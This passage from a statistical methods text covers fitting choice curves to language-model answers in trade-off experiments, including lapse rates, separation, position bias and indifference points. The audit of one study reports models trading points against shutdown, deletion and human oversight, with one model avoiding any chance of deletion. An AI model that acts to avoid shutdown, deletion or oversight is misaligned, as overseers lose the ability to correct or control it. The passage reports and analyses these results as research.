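The S-shaped curve rises from a lower limit of γ to an upper limit of 1 − λ. Its midpoint is m, and its slope is b. Lapses that end in "break" raise the lower limit, and lapses that end in "keep" reduce the upper one. In the example, γ is 0, λ is 0.2, m is 3 doublings and b is 1.2.

The midpoint stays at N = 8, but the choice probability there is now 0.40, halfway between the limits. The 50 percent point, in doublings, is

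m + (1 / b) × ln[(0.5 − γ) / (0.5 − λ)]

which gives 3 + ln(0.5 / 0.3) / 1.2 = 3.43 doublings, or N = 10.7. An ordinary logistic fit, which fixes the limits at 0 and 1, finds neither number.

| People spared (N) | Original curve | Curve with an upper limit of 0.8 | Ordinary logistic fit to that curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
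| 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 32 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The ordinary fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the missing "break" answers at high stakes. Its slope is 0.80 instead of 1.2, and its midpoint is 13.9 people instead of 8. If the upper limit were below 0.5, the curve would never reach 50 percent, although its midpoint would still be 8.

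Lapses distort the results less if they favor each option equally often. With limits of 0.1 and 0.9, the midpoint and the 50 percent point are both 8, and an ordinary fit gives the correct value for both, though with a slope of only 0.74. This is a good reason to vary the order of the options. Suppose the model picks whichever option comes first in a fifth of runs. If "keep" always comes first, the curve levels off at 0.8 and the 50 percent point moves to 10.7. Alternating the order gives limits of 0.1 and 0.9 and leaves the 50 percent point at 8.

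The upper limit is hard to estimate unless the stakes go high enough for the curve to flatten. With 50 runs at each of the seven levels and the lower limit fixed at 0, the standard error of the upper limit is about 0.06, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.92. Adding runs at N = 128 and 256 would narrow this interval more than adding them near the midpoint.

### Three stray answers in five hundred

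A few lapses can greatly change the slope of a steep curve. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) provide an example in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told nine models to maximize their points in a game by choosing 1, 2 or 3, each worth that many points. Choosing 3 also brought "a momentary feeling of pain", with its intensity given either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second version, choosing 2 brought pleasure instead. They ran every prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1 and fitted logistic curves to the share of runs in which the model chose 3. Without any pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

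On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose 3 in all 50 runs at levels 1 and 2, in 15 runs at level 3 and in none at level 4. It chose 3 in two runs at level 5, in one at level 6 and in none at higher levels. Refitting the counts reproduces the published slope of −2.79 per level and gives a 50 percent point of 2.9.

That slope is finite only because of the three stray answers at levels 5 and 6. Without them, level 3 would be the only level with mixed answers, and the data would be separated. Adding a lower limit of just under 0.01 accounts for the stray answers, and the best curve is then a vertical step at level 3. This step fits much better than the published curve, with a deviance of 8 instead of 31. The 50 percent point hardly changes, since the raw shares also cross one half between levels 2 and 3.

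### Curves that turn back

Cohere's model Command R+ went back to choosing 3 at the highest level of the verbal pain scale. The table gives the share of recorded answers that were 3, the logistic fit, and the best fit by any curve that never rises.

| Pain | Observed share choosing 3 | Logistic fit | Best curve that never rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely mild | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| very mild | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
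| mild | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| moderate | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| intense | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| very intense | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| extremely intense | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| excruciating | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The logistic slope is −0.55 per level, with a p-value below 0.001. With the phrases numbered as levels 1 to 8, the fitted 50 percent point is 7.2, close to "extremely intense", where Command R+ never chose 3. The small p-value shows only that the answers changed in some way with the level.

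Keeling and colleagues also report a goodness-of-fit statistic of 83.96 for this curve. Recomputing it from the counts shows that it compares the fitted curve with a flat line, so it is another test of the slope. The deviance, which compares the fitted curve with the counts, is 296, but would be about 6 if the curve were correct.

They noticed the reversal, called the trade-off imperfect, and attributed it to the model not registering the intended order of the phrases. Results from Claude 3 Opus give this some support, because the model refused to play in 38 of 50 runs at "extremely intense" but in only 4 at "excruciating". If they are right, the model may weigh pain against points quite consistently, and the mistake lies in numbering the phrases from 1 to 8. A researcher could check by asking the model to rank the phrases by severity. The explanation may not cover every case, though. GPT-4o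 never chose 3 when 2 brought "extremely intense" pleasure, but chose it in 27 of 50 runs when the pleasure was "exhilarating". For this reversal, they also suggest that safety training may have led the model to associate exhilaration with danger.

Numerical scales can produce irregular curves too. In *Cash or Comfort?*, some models rejected rewards of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000 but accepted nearby sums. DeepSeek-V3 did this for waiting time and Llama 3.3 for hunger. Most of the models also turned down or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience. When asked why, they often replied that such an offer was suspicious. A logistic fit over 100 prices smooths out a few rejections at round numbers. Its 50 percent point may still describe most prices well, but it would poorly predict the model's choice at €100.

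### An audit of 48 curves

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, adapted the points game to things that might matter to an AI system. In five versions, choosing 3 led to a reduction in GPU capacity (the computing power available to the model), a restriction of its capabilities, a shutdown, a chance of deletion or a period of human oversight. In a sixth, choosing 2 led to free time. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at ranks from 0 to 10, with 50 runs per rank, or 550 for each combination of model and stake. Rank 0 meant the stated consequence would not occur, so it served as a control.

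The temperature is not reported, so the slopes are hard to compare with those of the original pain study, which used a temperature of 1. The prompt asked for a single digit, which should keep the 50 percent point the same at different temperatures in a model that answers straight away. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason first, so their 50 percent points could depend on the temperature.

Rank had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations. Mikaelson and colleagues report that 15 of these had a switch point (their term for the 50 percent point) between 0 and 10, but their table of results has 16. They sorted all 48 combinations by the size and smoothness of the change, and found no trade-off in 26, a weak one in 17, a threshold in four and a gradual adaptation in one.

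| Model and stake | Slope per rank | Switch point | Pattern of choosing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, capability restriction | −0.20 | 15.97 | slight decline, always the majority choice |
| Claude Opus 4.1, deletion | −4.61 | 0.50 | always at rank 0, never from rank 1 up |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, deletion | −4.63 | 4.50 | always up to rank 4, never from rank 5 up |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPU reduction | −1.16 | 1.42 | always at ranks 0 and 2, never at other ranks |
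| Gemini 2.5 Pro, capability restriction | −0.72 | 5.15 | gradual decline from nearly always to almost never |

#### Two perfect steps

The switch points for deletion, 0.50 and 4.50, lie halfway between two tested ranks only because the data are separated. Sonnet 4.5's answers show only that it switched somewhere between ranks 4 and 5.

Opus 4.1 switched its choice when the chance of deletion rose from zero to the smallest value tested. It may avoid any option that could lead to its deletion, however small the chance. Without the control at rank 0, its curve would have been flat, and the same analysis would have shown no trade-off.

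The published p-value for both steps is below 10^−300 because the analysis assigned a p-value of 0, rather than calculating one, when the software reported perfect separation. In a follow-up with 10 runs per rank, the prompt said that this was the final round of the game. Sonnet 4.5 again switched completely, this time between ranks 3 and 4, but the published p-value is 0.998. Opus 4.1 repeated its step after rank 0, again with a p-value below 10^−300. The very different p-values for two perfect steps must therefore come from how the software handled separation.

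The slopes are no more informative. Maximum likelihood, the stated method, gives no finite slope for a perfect step. But the published values exactly match those from a ridge penalty with 50 runs per rank, if the penalty corresponds to a normal prior on the slope with a standard deviation of 1. In the follow-up, the slope for Opus 4.1 weakened from −4.61 to −2.54, which matches the same penalty with 10 runs. A reader could easily mistake this change for a weaker aversion to deletion in the final round, although the pattern of answers was identical.

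#### A significant zigzag

For Sonnet 4.5 on GPU reduction, the published effect size, slope and switch point together imply the pattern in the table. The model chose 3 in every run at ranks 0 and 2, and in none at the other ranks. The logistic curve predicts shares of 0.62 at rank 1 and 0.34 at rank 2. Its deviance is about 245, compared with an average of 9 for a correct curve, yet the p-value for the slope is 10^−20.

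Mikaelson and colleagues classify this curve as unstable, which is fair. But they also count 1.42 among the switch points within the tested range, as though it marked a single change from one choice to the other. The model changed its answer three times between ranks 0 and 3.

#### One gradual curve, and perhaps more

Gemini 2.5 Pro on capability restriction is the only one of the 48 combinations classed as gradual, and it is well suited to a logistic fit. The fitted share choosing 3 falls from 0.98 at rank 0 to 0.03 at rank 10. It passes three quarters at about rank 3.6 and one quarter at about rank 6.7, so several ranks have mixed answers. With 50 runs per rank, the 95 percent interval for the switch point is roughly 4.8 to 5.5.

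Their rule for calling a curve gradual is probably too strict. It requires that the raw shares never reverse from one rank to the next, even by a single answer. If Gemini's true curve were exactly the fitted one, random variation alone would cause at least one reversal in more than half of experiments this size. GPT-4o had almost the same slope on capability restriction, −0.73, and its share varied by 90 percentage points, but it was classed as "weak" because its pattern counted as unstable.

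The effect size is also a problem because it compares the average share at ranks 0 to 5 with the average at ranks 6 to 10. The two perfect steps for deletion get very different effect sizes, 0.58 for Opus 4.1 and 2.89 for Sonnet 4.5, only because they occur at different ranks. A perfect step between ranks 5 and 6 would make the formula divide by zero. The main finding, that only five of 48 combinations show coherent preferences, therefore depends partly on these rules. The number of orderly curves is lower than the 23 significant slopes suggest, but may well be higher than five.

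### Midpoints beyond the tested range

GPT-5's switch point for capability restriction is 15.97, on a scale that ends at 10. The fitted share choosing 3 falls only from 0.96 at rank 0 to 0.77 at rank 10, so GPT-5 never came near an even split. The prompt reused the wording of the shutdown scale, in which rank 10 stood for "the longest shutdown imaginable", so a rank of 15.97 has no meaning.

The estimate would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve even if the scale had no natural end. A probit curve with the same values at ranks 0 and 10 crosses one half at 17.1 instead. Fieller's method, applied to the published slope and switch point, gives a 95 percent interval from about 12.8 to 24.3. That interval assumes that the decline continues at the same rate on the log-odds scale. If the curve levelled off at 0.7, it would never cross one half.

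Seven of the 23 significant combinations have switch points outside the tested range. GPT-4o's switch point for shutdown is −5.56, which would mean a negative amount of shutdown. Keeling and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting switch points only for models whose majority choice changed. Llama 3.1-405b had a significant slope on their numerical pain scale, but it still chose 3 in 34 of 50 runs at the highest level. A fit to its counts would put the switch point at 10.4.

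*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) varied an amount of fuel instead of a rank. Models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or use fuel to go round it. The briefing said that the model's morality would count towards its score but did not mention animals. The share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17 percent when a detour took 1 unit of fuel to 38.7 percent when it took 8.

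A straight line through those two log-odds would reach an even split at 10.9 units on the raw price scale, or at 18.7 on a doubling scale, and the data cannot show which is right. The experiment could not simply include higher prices, because the researchers used rocks to check that the models understood the prices. Driving over a rock used 10 units of fuel, so if a detour used more than that, driving over the rock would save fuel and the check would no longer work.

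Brazilek and colleagues report elasticities rather than a 50 percent point. Their elasticity is the percentage change in the share of animals driven over for a one percent rise in price, and for Sonnet 5 it is about 0.5. An elasticity can be calculated even if the curve never crosses 50 percent, but its value depends on whether the researcher counts animals killed or animals spared. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which drove over only 3 of 712 animals at the standard price of 2 units, the estimate is above 1 for animals killed but only −0.026 for animals spared. The raw shares are easier to interpret. The share of animals Terra drove over rose by about 4 percentage points over the whole price range, and it still spared 95 percent of the animals at the highest price.

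Three other models sometimes killed fewer animals at a higher price. This could be a real irregularity or noise. Three runs of the benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with identical settings, gave rates of 38.7, 40.3 and 45.1 percent, so a dip of a few points is weak evidence of a real irregularity.

#### Bounds are not prices

When a model's price lay outside the tested range, *Cash or Comfort?* gave a bound instead of an extrapolated number. Mixtral's price, for example, is below €0.10 for an hour of hunger and above €1,000 for pain at half the user's tolerance. This is the right way to report a single curve. The paper's averages, however, include the bounds as if they were exact prices.

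The average price of €192.96 for pain therefore includes €1,000 for Mixtral, which never accepted any sum. The average for the other five models is €31.55, and most of that comes from GPT-4o's €148.74. The median of all six is €3.32, and it would be the same whether Mixtral's price were €1,001 or €1 million. The median is therefore the better summary as long as fewer than half of the prices are only lower bounds and fewer than half are only upper bounds.

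### Flat curves

Some curves have no crossing because the model gives the same answer at every level. Gemini 1.5 Pro never changed its answer in any of the six versions of the points game that Mikaelson and colleagues used. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers varied a little but with no clear trend, and its fitted switch points include 68.83 and −51.07. The switch point is calculated by dividing by the slope, so it can take almost any value when the slope is close to zero.

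A flat curve shows that the stakes did not change the answers over the tested range, but the model may still have distinguished the levels. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) ran the original pain game on Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B-it, with 50 runs per level at a temperature of 1. Gemma almost always avoided the painful option, however mild the pain, but a linear model could estimate the stated pain intensity from Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the prompt.

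This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Bianco and Shiller fitted and assessed their linear models on the same prompts, and different intensities necessarily involve different words. But it fits an idea from the original study, that safety training could hide a graded response behind a general rule against choosing pain. Token probabilities may help to test this, because the gap between the scores for 2 and 3 can change with the intensity even when nearly every sampled answer is 2. With a gap of 6, the model would choose 3 about once in 400 runs, and with a gap of 9 about once in 8,000, a difference too small to detect with an ordinary number of sampled answers.

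Nearly fixed answers also limit what a study can conclude about the values behind them, because many different value functions would predict the same choices. In the stock-trading task in Marks and Vollberg's *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, answers varied appreciably in only one condition, so only that condition could do much to distinguish between these functions.

A smooth average curve can also hide flat or stepped individual curves. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) plots how often models would sacrifice some people to save others against the number of lives saved per life lost. Most of the curves were S-shaped with written dilemmas. With images, many were flatter, and one model, LLaVA-v1.6-34B, chose to act almost every time. The study used a temperature of 0, so the gradual curves probably come from averaging over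 dilemmas in which a model switches its answer at different ratios. If so, their slopes reflect how much the dilemmas differ, not how much a model's answers vary within each one.

### Checking a fit

The first check is to plot the raw share and the number of runs at every stakes level before looking at the fitted curve. Most of the problems above are obvious in such a plot. For a midpoint to be meaningful, the shares should be clearly below one half at one end of the range, clearly above it at the other, and cross it only once. An even split at one level followed by a return to the original answer does not establish a midpoint.

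#### Deviance

A deviance test shows whether the counts lie further from the curve than chance would explain. With seven stakes levels, the deviance of a correct two-parameter curve exceeds 11.1 in only 5 percent of experiments. The test has to compare the curve with the counts, because comparing it with a flat line can only show that the slope is not zero.

A curve with the wrong shape can still pass the test. For the promise dilemma with an upper limit of 0.8, an ordinary logistic fit would fail in only about 37 percent of experiments with 50 runs per level, compared with about 97 percent with 200 runs per level. A researcher who suspects lapses should instead refit the curve with a free upper limit and test whether the fit improves. With 50 runs per level, this second test would detect the limit well over half of the time because it is designed for one specific kind of misfit.

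The usual deviance cut-offs can be wrong when a curve predicts almost no answers of one kind at some levels, as steep curves do. A parametric bootstrap can then show how often chance alone would produce a deviance as large as the observed one. Pooling several wordings can make the test reject a curve with the right shape, because differences between the wordings add variation that the test does not account for. Testing each wording separately avoids this.

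#### A fit that assumes no shape

Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never changes direction, without assuming an S-shape. For a rising curve, the researcher starts with the raw shares and looks for any level with a lower share than the level before it. The researcher replaces both shares with their average, weighted by the number of runs at each level, and repeats this until no reversals are left. The same procedure, with the direction reversed, produced the last column of the Command R+ table.

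For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the numerical pain scale, the deviance falls from 31 with the logistic curve to 3 with the isotonic one. The answers therefore follow a consistent direction, but the logistic curve's S-shape does not fit them. Drawing straight lines between the isotonic values gives a 50 percent point of 2.7, close to the logistic 2.9, so the switch point is reasonably reliable even though the slope is not.

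For Command R+ on the verbal scale, the deviance is still about 178 with the isotonic curve. No curve that only falls can fit these answers, so adding lapse rates or changing the link function would not help. The estimated switch point also depends on the fit. The isotonic curve crosses one half between "intense" and "very intense", while the logistic curve crosses it more than a level later. The accurate way to report these answers is a table of the raw shares, with a note that the model switched twice.

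The isotonic fit follows chance variation more closely than a logistic curve does, and it gives no slope. It also cannot extrapolate beyond the tested range of stakes. This is an advantage when estimating the 50 percent point, because the fit can never place it outside that range, at a value such as 15.97.

#### Reporting a missing midpoint

If the curve does not cross one half within the tested range, the researcher should report a bound. For GPT-5 on capability restriction, the bound would be "no switch up to rank 10, where the model still chose 3 in about three quarters of runs". If the estimate lies inside the range but its confidence interval extends beyond the highest level, the researcher can report the lower end and leave the upper end open.

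When the scale allows it, testing higher stakes is better than extrapolating. In the promise dilemma, a model that still keeps the promise in most runs at N = 64 can be tested at 128, 256 and 512 people. If the share of broken promises levels off below one half, runs at even higher stakes can confirm that limit but will not produce a 50 percent point.

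## Whether the 50 percent point is an indifference rate

The 50 percent point describes how often the model gives each answer, and an even split implies equal value only under certain conditions. Suppose the promise dilemma gives a clean curve that crosses one half once, at N = 8. If those conditions hold, the model values sparing eight people a broken arm exactly as much as keeping the promise. Eight is then an indifference rate, the amount of one value that a chooser considers worth exactly a given amount of another. *Cash or Comfort?* treated its 50 percent points as indifference rates when it called them prices.

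### What an even split has to rest on

Let d(N) be the value of breaking the promise to spare N people, minus the value of keeping it. Let e be the noise in a single run. The model breaks the promise whenever d(N) + e is above zero, so

P(break) = Pr(e > −d(N))

If the noise e is as likely to be positive as negative, and so favours neither option, this probability equals one half exactly where d(N) is zero, which is where the two options have equal value. The argument also requires two assumptions: the choice depends only on the difference in value and the noise, and d(N) depends only on what the options contain, not on their order or labels.

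When the answer is one word, sampling noise meets the condition, because the sampler adds random numbers from the same distribution to both scores. Other sources of variation may not meet it. In the earlier example, a fifth of runs keep the promise at any stakes, so the noise is biased towards keeping it and the 50 percent point moves to 10.7 people. Temperature can also move the point when the model writes something before it answers.

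Inferring values from token scores requires a further assumption. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, assume that each token's score equals the option's value times a fixed scale, plus a constant that all tokens in the prompt share. Equal scores then mean equal values. They stress that a model's architecture doesn't guarantee the assumed relationship, so they tested it on twelve models that chose between investment portfolios with stated returns and risks. Some results support the assumption. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, were rare.

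However, adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two changed the odds between those two in all twelve models. The change was largest for Google's Gemma 4, whose average score on this test corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds. In the promise dilemma, a shift of that size, perhaps after adding the option of hinting at the secret, would move the 50 percent point from 8 people to about 39 or to fewer than 2, depending on the direction of the shift. The odds between two options therefore depend on more than the difference between their values.

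The same is true of people. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 104 people set the probabilities of different ways to divide $10 with someone else. For 42 percent of them, adding an option sometimes raised the probability of an existing one. Hashidate and Yoshihara explain this with a model of a selfish chooser who is reluctant to commit to a selfish option when a generous one is available. In their illustrative version, two options that pay the chooser the same amount are equally likely, no matter how much more generous one of them is. We would then learn nothing from an even split about the norm that makes the chooser hesitate.

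### How the order of the options moves the point

Suppose the model favours whichever option comes first, with a bias of 1.2 in log-odds. The curve becomes

log-odds of breaking the promise = −3.6 + 1.2 × log2(N) + b

where b is 1.2 when the prompt lists "break" first and −1.2 when it lists "keep" first. Setting the log-odds to zero gives log2(N) = 3 − b / 1.2. The 50 percent point is therefore at 2 doublings, or N = 4, in one order and at 4 doublings, or N = 16, in the other. A researcher who used only one order would be wrong by a factor of two.

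The shift in doublings is the bias divided by the slope, so a given bias moves a flatter curve further. With a slope of 0.6 and the same bias, the two points would be at 2 and 32 people.

The usual remedy is to run both orders equally often and average the shares.

| People spared (N) | "Break" listed first | "Keep" listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
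| 4 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Averaging restores the 50 percent point to 8 but flattens the curve. At N = 8, the choice probability in each order rises at a rate of 1.2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.213 per doubling. A logistic curve with slope s rises at a rate of s / 4 where it crosses one half, so the averaged curve's slope there is 4 × 0.213, or about 0.85.

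Averaging the log-odds instead of the shares keeps the slope at 1.2, because +1.2 and −1.2 cancel. Buchanan and Foster do this with the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B". Swapping the options reverses the part that comes from their content but leaves the bias towards "A" unchanged, so

content = (log-odds in one order − log-odds in the swapped order) / 2

Half the sum of the two gives the bias. With sampled answers, a logistic regression with a term for order serves nearly the same purpose, but it assumes that the bias is the same at every stakes level. Buchanan and Foster found that the bias can vary a lot. For the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the average bias was 0.30 towards the first option in one set of portfolio pairs and about 0.99 towards the second in pairs drawn at random. Taking half the difference separately at each stakes level still works when the bias varies, as long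 as the bias at that level is the same in both orders.

Asking the model to reason first does not reliably remove position bias. Buchanan and Foster tried it with four small open-weight models, and the bias grew in all of them and changed direction in Qwen3-8B. Reasoning also made the models respond more to the portfolios themselves, so the bias is easier to judge relative to that response. For Llama 3.1 8B, listing a portfolio first was worth as much as 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and about 14 with it.

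### When a model gives the same letter in both orders

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for averaging answers over both orders of the options. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, "A" or "B", with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They asked every question in both orders and pooled the counts. Models sometimes gave the same letter in both orders. In a sample of such close pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

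Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as the model's way of expressing indifference when the question does not allow a tie, much as a person with no preference might always tick the first box. On this view, averaging over the two orders correctly records "always A" as an even split. As evidence, they report that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predicted held-out choices markedly better than utilities fitted without averaging. They also give an example in which GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when it chose between $3,000 and a car. When the amount was $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it took the car.

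A fixed bias that expresses nothing would also produce both results. If the bias is added to the log-odds, averaging removes it and improves the fit. The bias also decides the answer only where the values are close. At a temperature of 0, the biased model in the promise dilemma would choose the first option at every N between 4 and 16, so the averaged share would be exactly one half throughout that range. Similarly, GPT-4o's answers about the car put its switching point between $1,000 and $10,000, but they do not show that it valued the car at $3,000.

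Buchanan and Foster's results partly support Mazeika and colleagues. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models gave one letter about 95 percent of the time or more on average, so equal value produced a very uneven split within a single order. In the seven open-weight models, position decided more answers as the options became closer in value. It decided none of 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was better on both counts, 14 percent of those that required a trade-off, and 42 percent of those in which the fitted values were equal.

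*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) raises a more serious objection. It compares a model that answers by position to a student who marks the first option without reading the question. An examiner who swaps the options on half the papers will find the student perfectly balanced. The study gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each 40 times, with 20 runs in each option order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 20 runs of each order, so its choice rate averaged exactly 0.50.

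They call this a position lock and measured how often it occurred when they accessed the same model in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61 percent of the dilemmas through Anthropic's command-line client, 39 percent through the plain API and 22 percent with reasoning switched on. A model that guessed at random would appear locked on about a third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas through a client that left it little room to reason, but on only 22 percent with reasoning enabled. It seems unlikely that the model was indifferent in all 18 dilemmas when it had little room to reason.

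A defender could reply that a model may have no preference until it has thought about the question, so each reading is right for its own setting. Won and colleagues do not treat the answers given with reasoning as the model's true values. But this reply does not justify relying on the averaged figure alone, because that figure looks the same whether the model compared the options or ignored them.

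If the model keeps the promise in both option orders at N = 1 and breaks it in both at N = 64, its answers depend on the content, and choosing the same letter in both orders at levels in between suggests that the two sides are close. If it chooses the same letter in both orders at every level, the averaged curve is flat and has no meaningful 50 percent point. A strong but incomplete bias toward one letter can still produce an orderly averaged curve. With a bias of 4.8 in log-odds, the averaged share of answers that break the promise would rise from 0.38 at N = 1 to 0.62 at N = 64 and cross one half at N = 8, even though the more common letter would be the same in both orders at every level. Publishing the results for each order separately lets readers see this bias.

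### Neutral answers

Another way to test whether "always A" expresses indifference is to offer the model a neutral answer. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o rated the relative value of lives in different countries. It appeared to favour some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but consistently rated the lives as equal on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. This fits the idea that a forced choice can make a weak tendency, or just a habit of answering, look like a ranking.

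Other evidence suggests that a neutral option doesn't always change the balance among the other answers. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "prefer not to answer" to several tests of social bias. Models did use it, but the balance among their remaining answers rarely changed by more than 5 percentage points. In a graded dilemma, the 50 percent point among definite answers might likewise stay at 8 people even if most answers near that number became neutral. The forced-choice figure would then be a fair guide to which way the model leans, but not to how often it would give a definite answer when a neutral one was available.

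### A different threshold in every run

An even split can also occur when no single run treats the options as equal. Suppose that the model reasons before it answers, and that each run settles on its own threshold, such as "break the promise if it spares at least five people". Different runs arrive at different thresholds but apply them strictly. The choice probability at N is then the share of runs with a threshold of N or less:

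P(break at N) = Pr(threshold ≤ N)

The 50 percent point is the median threshold across runs. At N = 8, the threshold is below eight people in half of the runs and above eight in the other half. Calling the model indifferent at this point would be wrong, because each run clearly favors one option.

If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution on the doubling scale, centred on 3 doublings, this model produces exactly the same curve as the original promise dilemma. The average threshold is then about 15 people, almost twice the median, because a few runs have very large thresholds. A researcher summarizing all the runs with one rate would therefore have to justify using the median instead of the average.

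The median can also be very sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Suppose 55 percent of runs break the promise for four or more people, and the rest only for 64 or more, so the 50 percent point is 4. If a small change in the prompt reduced the first group to 45 percent, the 50 percent point would jump to 64, although neither threshold had changed. In such cases, the two thresholds and the share of runs with each are much more informative than the 50 percent point.

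Some evidence supports a mixture of this general kind. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) had open-weight models compare every possible pair of items in four sets, including jokes and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, with the order and wording varied. Several underlying rankings predicted the choices better than one. This result does not show that each run follows a single ranking, nor can choice frequencies alone. The model's written reasoning and its answers within one conversation can help to distinguish mixed runs from divided ones.

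### Equal value or no ranking

Some pairs of options may not be equal even though neither is better. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may judge neither better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make the law career better. But the person may still not judge it better, in which case the careers were not equal. This is the small-improvement argument. Raz took it to show that the options are incomparable, while Ruth Chang argued that they can be compared and are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Others reply that the person may not know which career is better, or that "better" has no sharp boundary.

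The argument suggests a test for the 50 percent point. If eight broken arms and the promise have equal value, adding one more person should tip the balance towards breaking the promise. With a noisy chooser, the balance tips only slightly. The running curve predicts a choice probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−1.2 × log2(9/8))) = 0.55

at N = 9. Reliably distinguishing 0.55 from 0.50 takes about 1,500 sampled answers at each level, so a share of 0.51 from 50 runs at N = 9 would be no evidence of incomparability. Token probabilities, where available, make the test much cheaper. A researcher can also improve the other side, for example by adding that the user would be especially grateful for the discretion, and check that the share moves the other way.

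A long plateau near 50 percent gives stronger reason to doubt that the crossing marks equal value. Suppose the share of broken promises is 0.48 at N = 4, 0.50 at 8, 0.51 at 16 and 0.52 at 32. Going from 8 to 32 people is a large improvement, but it raises the share by only 0.02, so the crossing at 8 is no better a candidate for equal value than 4 or 32.

Such a plateau has several possible causes. If the model always picks the same letter, averaging over the two orders produces a plateau, and the separate curves for each order reveal this. If the share is near one half in each order, the model may be guessing, perhaps because it ignores N. The researcher can check this by dropping the promise and asking whether the model would rather spare 8 people or 32. If it nearly always chooses 32, its answers are sensitive to the improvement, and the plateau looks more like the pattern that Raz and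 Chang describe. The plateau could still come from two groups of runs, one with thresholds below 4 and the other with thresholds above 32.

Forced choice does not distinguish between a model that ranks two options equally and one that has no ranking of them. Mazeika and colleagues mention that an agent might not decide between every pair of outcomes, but a question that accepts only "A" or "B" cannot record this. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offers a possible improvement by adding two answers to a set of moral dilemmas, "Equal" for actions that are equally valid and "Depends" for cases in which the model cannot decide. It excludes both from its value rankings but reports how often models use them. In the promise dilemma, a narrow peak of "Equal" answers around N = 8 would support an indifference rate, while "Depends" answers at every level from 4 to 32 would count against one.

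### From a point to a rate

The 50 percent point compares only the amounts in the prompt. Even if the model values one promise and eight broken arms equally, it might not value two promises and sixteen broken arms equally. Establishing a constant rate of eight to one requires evidence from other amounts.

The researcher can get that evidence directly by varying both sides of the dilemma. They might have the assistant break one, two or four promises, each to a different user, and find the 50 percent point for each number of promises.

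| Promises broken | 50 percent point if the rate is constant | 50 percent point in a model that discounts further promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 4 | 32 | 18 |

In the last column, the rate falls from 8 people per promise to 4.5. Both models give the same answer in the original dilemma.

The log-odds of the original curve rise by the same amount each time N doubles, so if scores track value, sparing a second person adds as much as going from 8 people to 16. In that case, value is far from proportional to the number of people, and the eighth person is not worth an eighth of a promise. The indifference rate could still be constant, but that depends on whether the value of keeping promises grows in the same way, which the shape of this curve does not show.

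In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a larger or smaller sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They fitted a logistic function for each delay and called the sum at which it crossed one half the indifference point. GPT-4o's indifference points fit a hyperbola much better than the exponential curve that a constant monthly discount rate would produce. This means that its discount rate fell as the delay grew, which a single indifference point could not have shown.

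### Exchange rates from many pairs

For their better-known exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues took a longer route. They first wrote outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be lives saved in a particular country or years of healthy life for a particular person. They collected forced choices between pairs of outcomes, usually asking each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and its own variance σ²:

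P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

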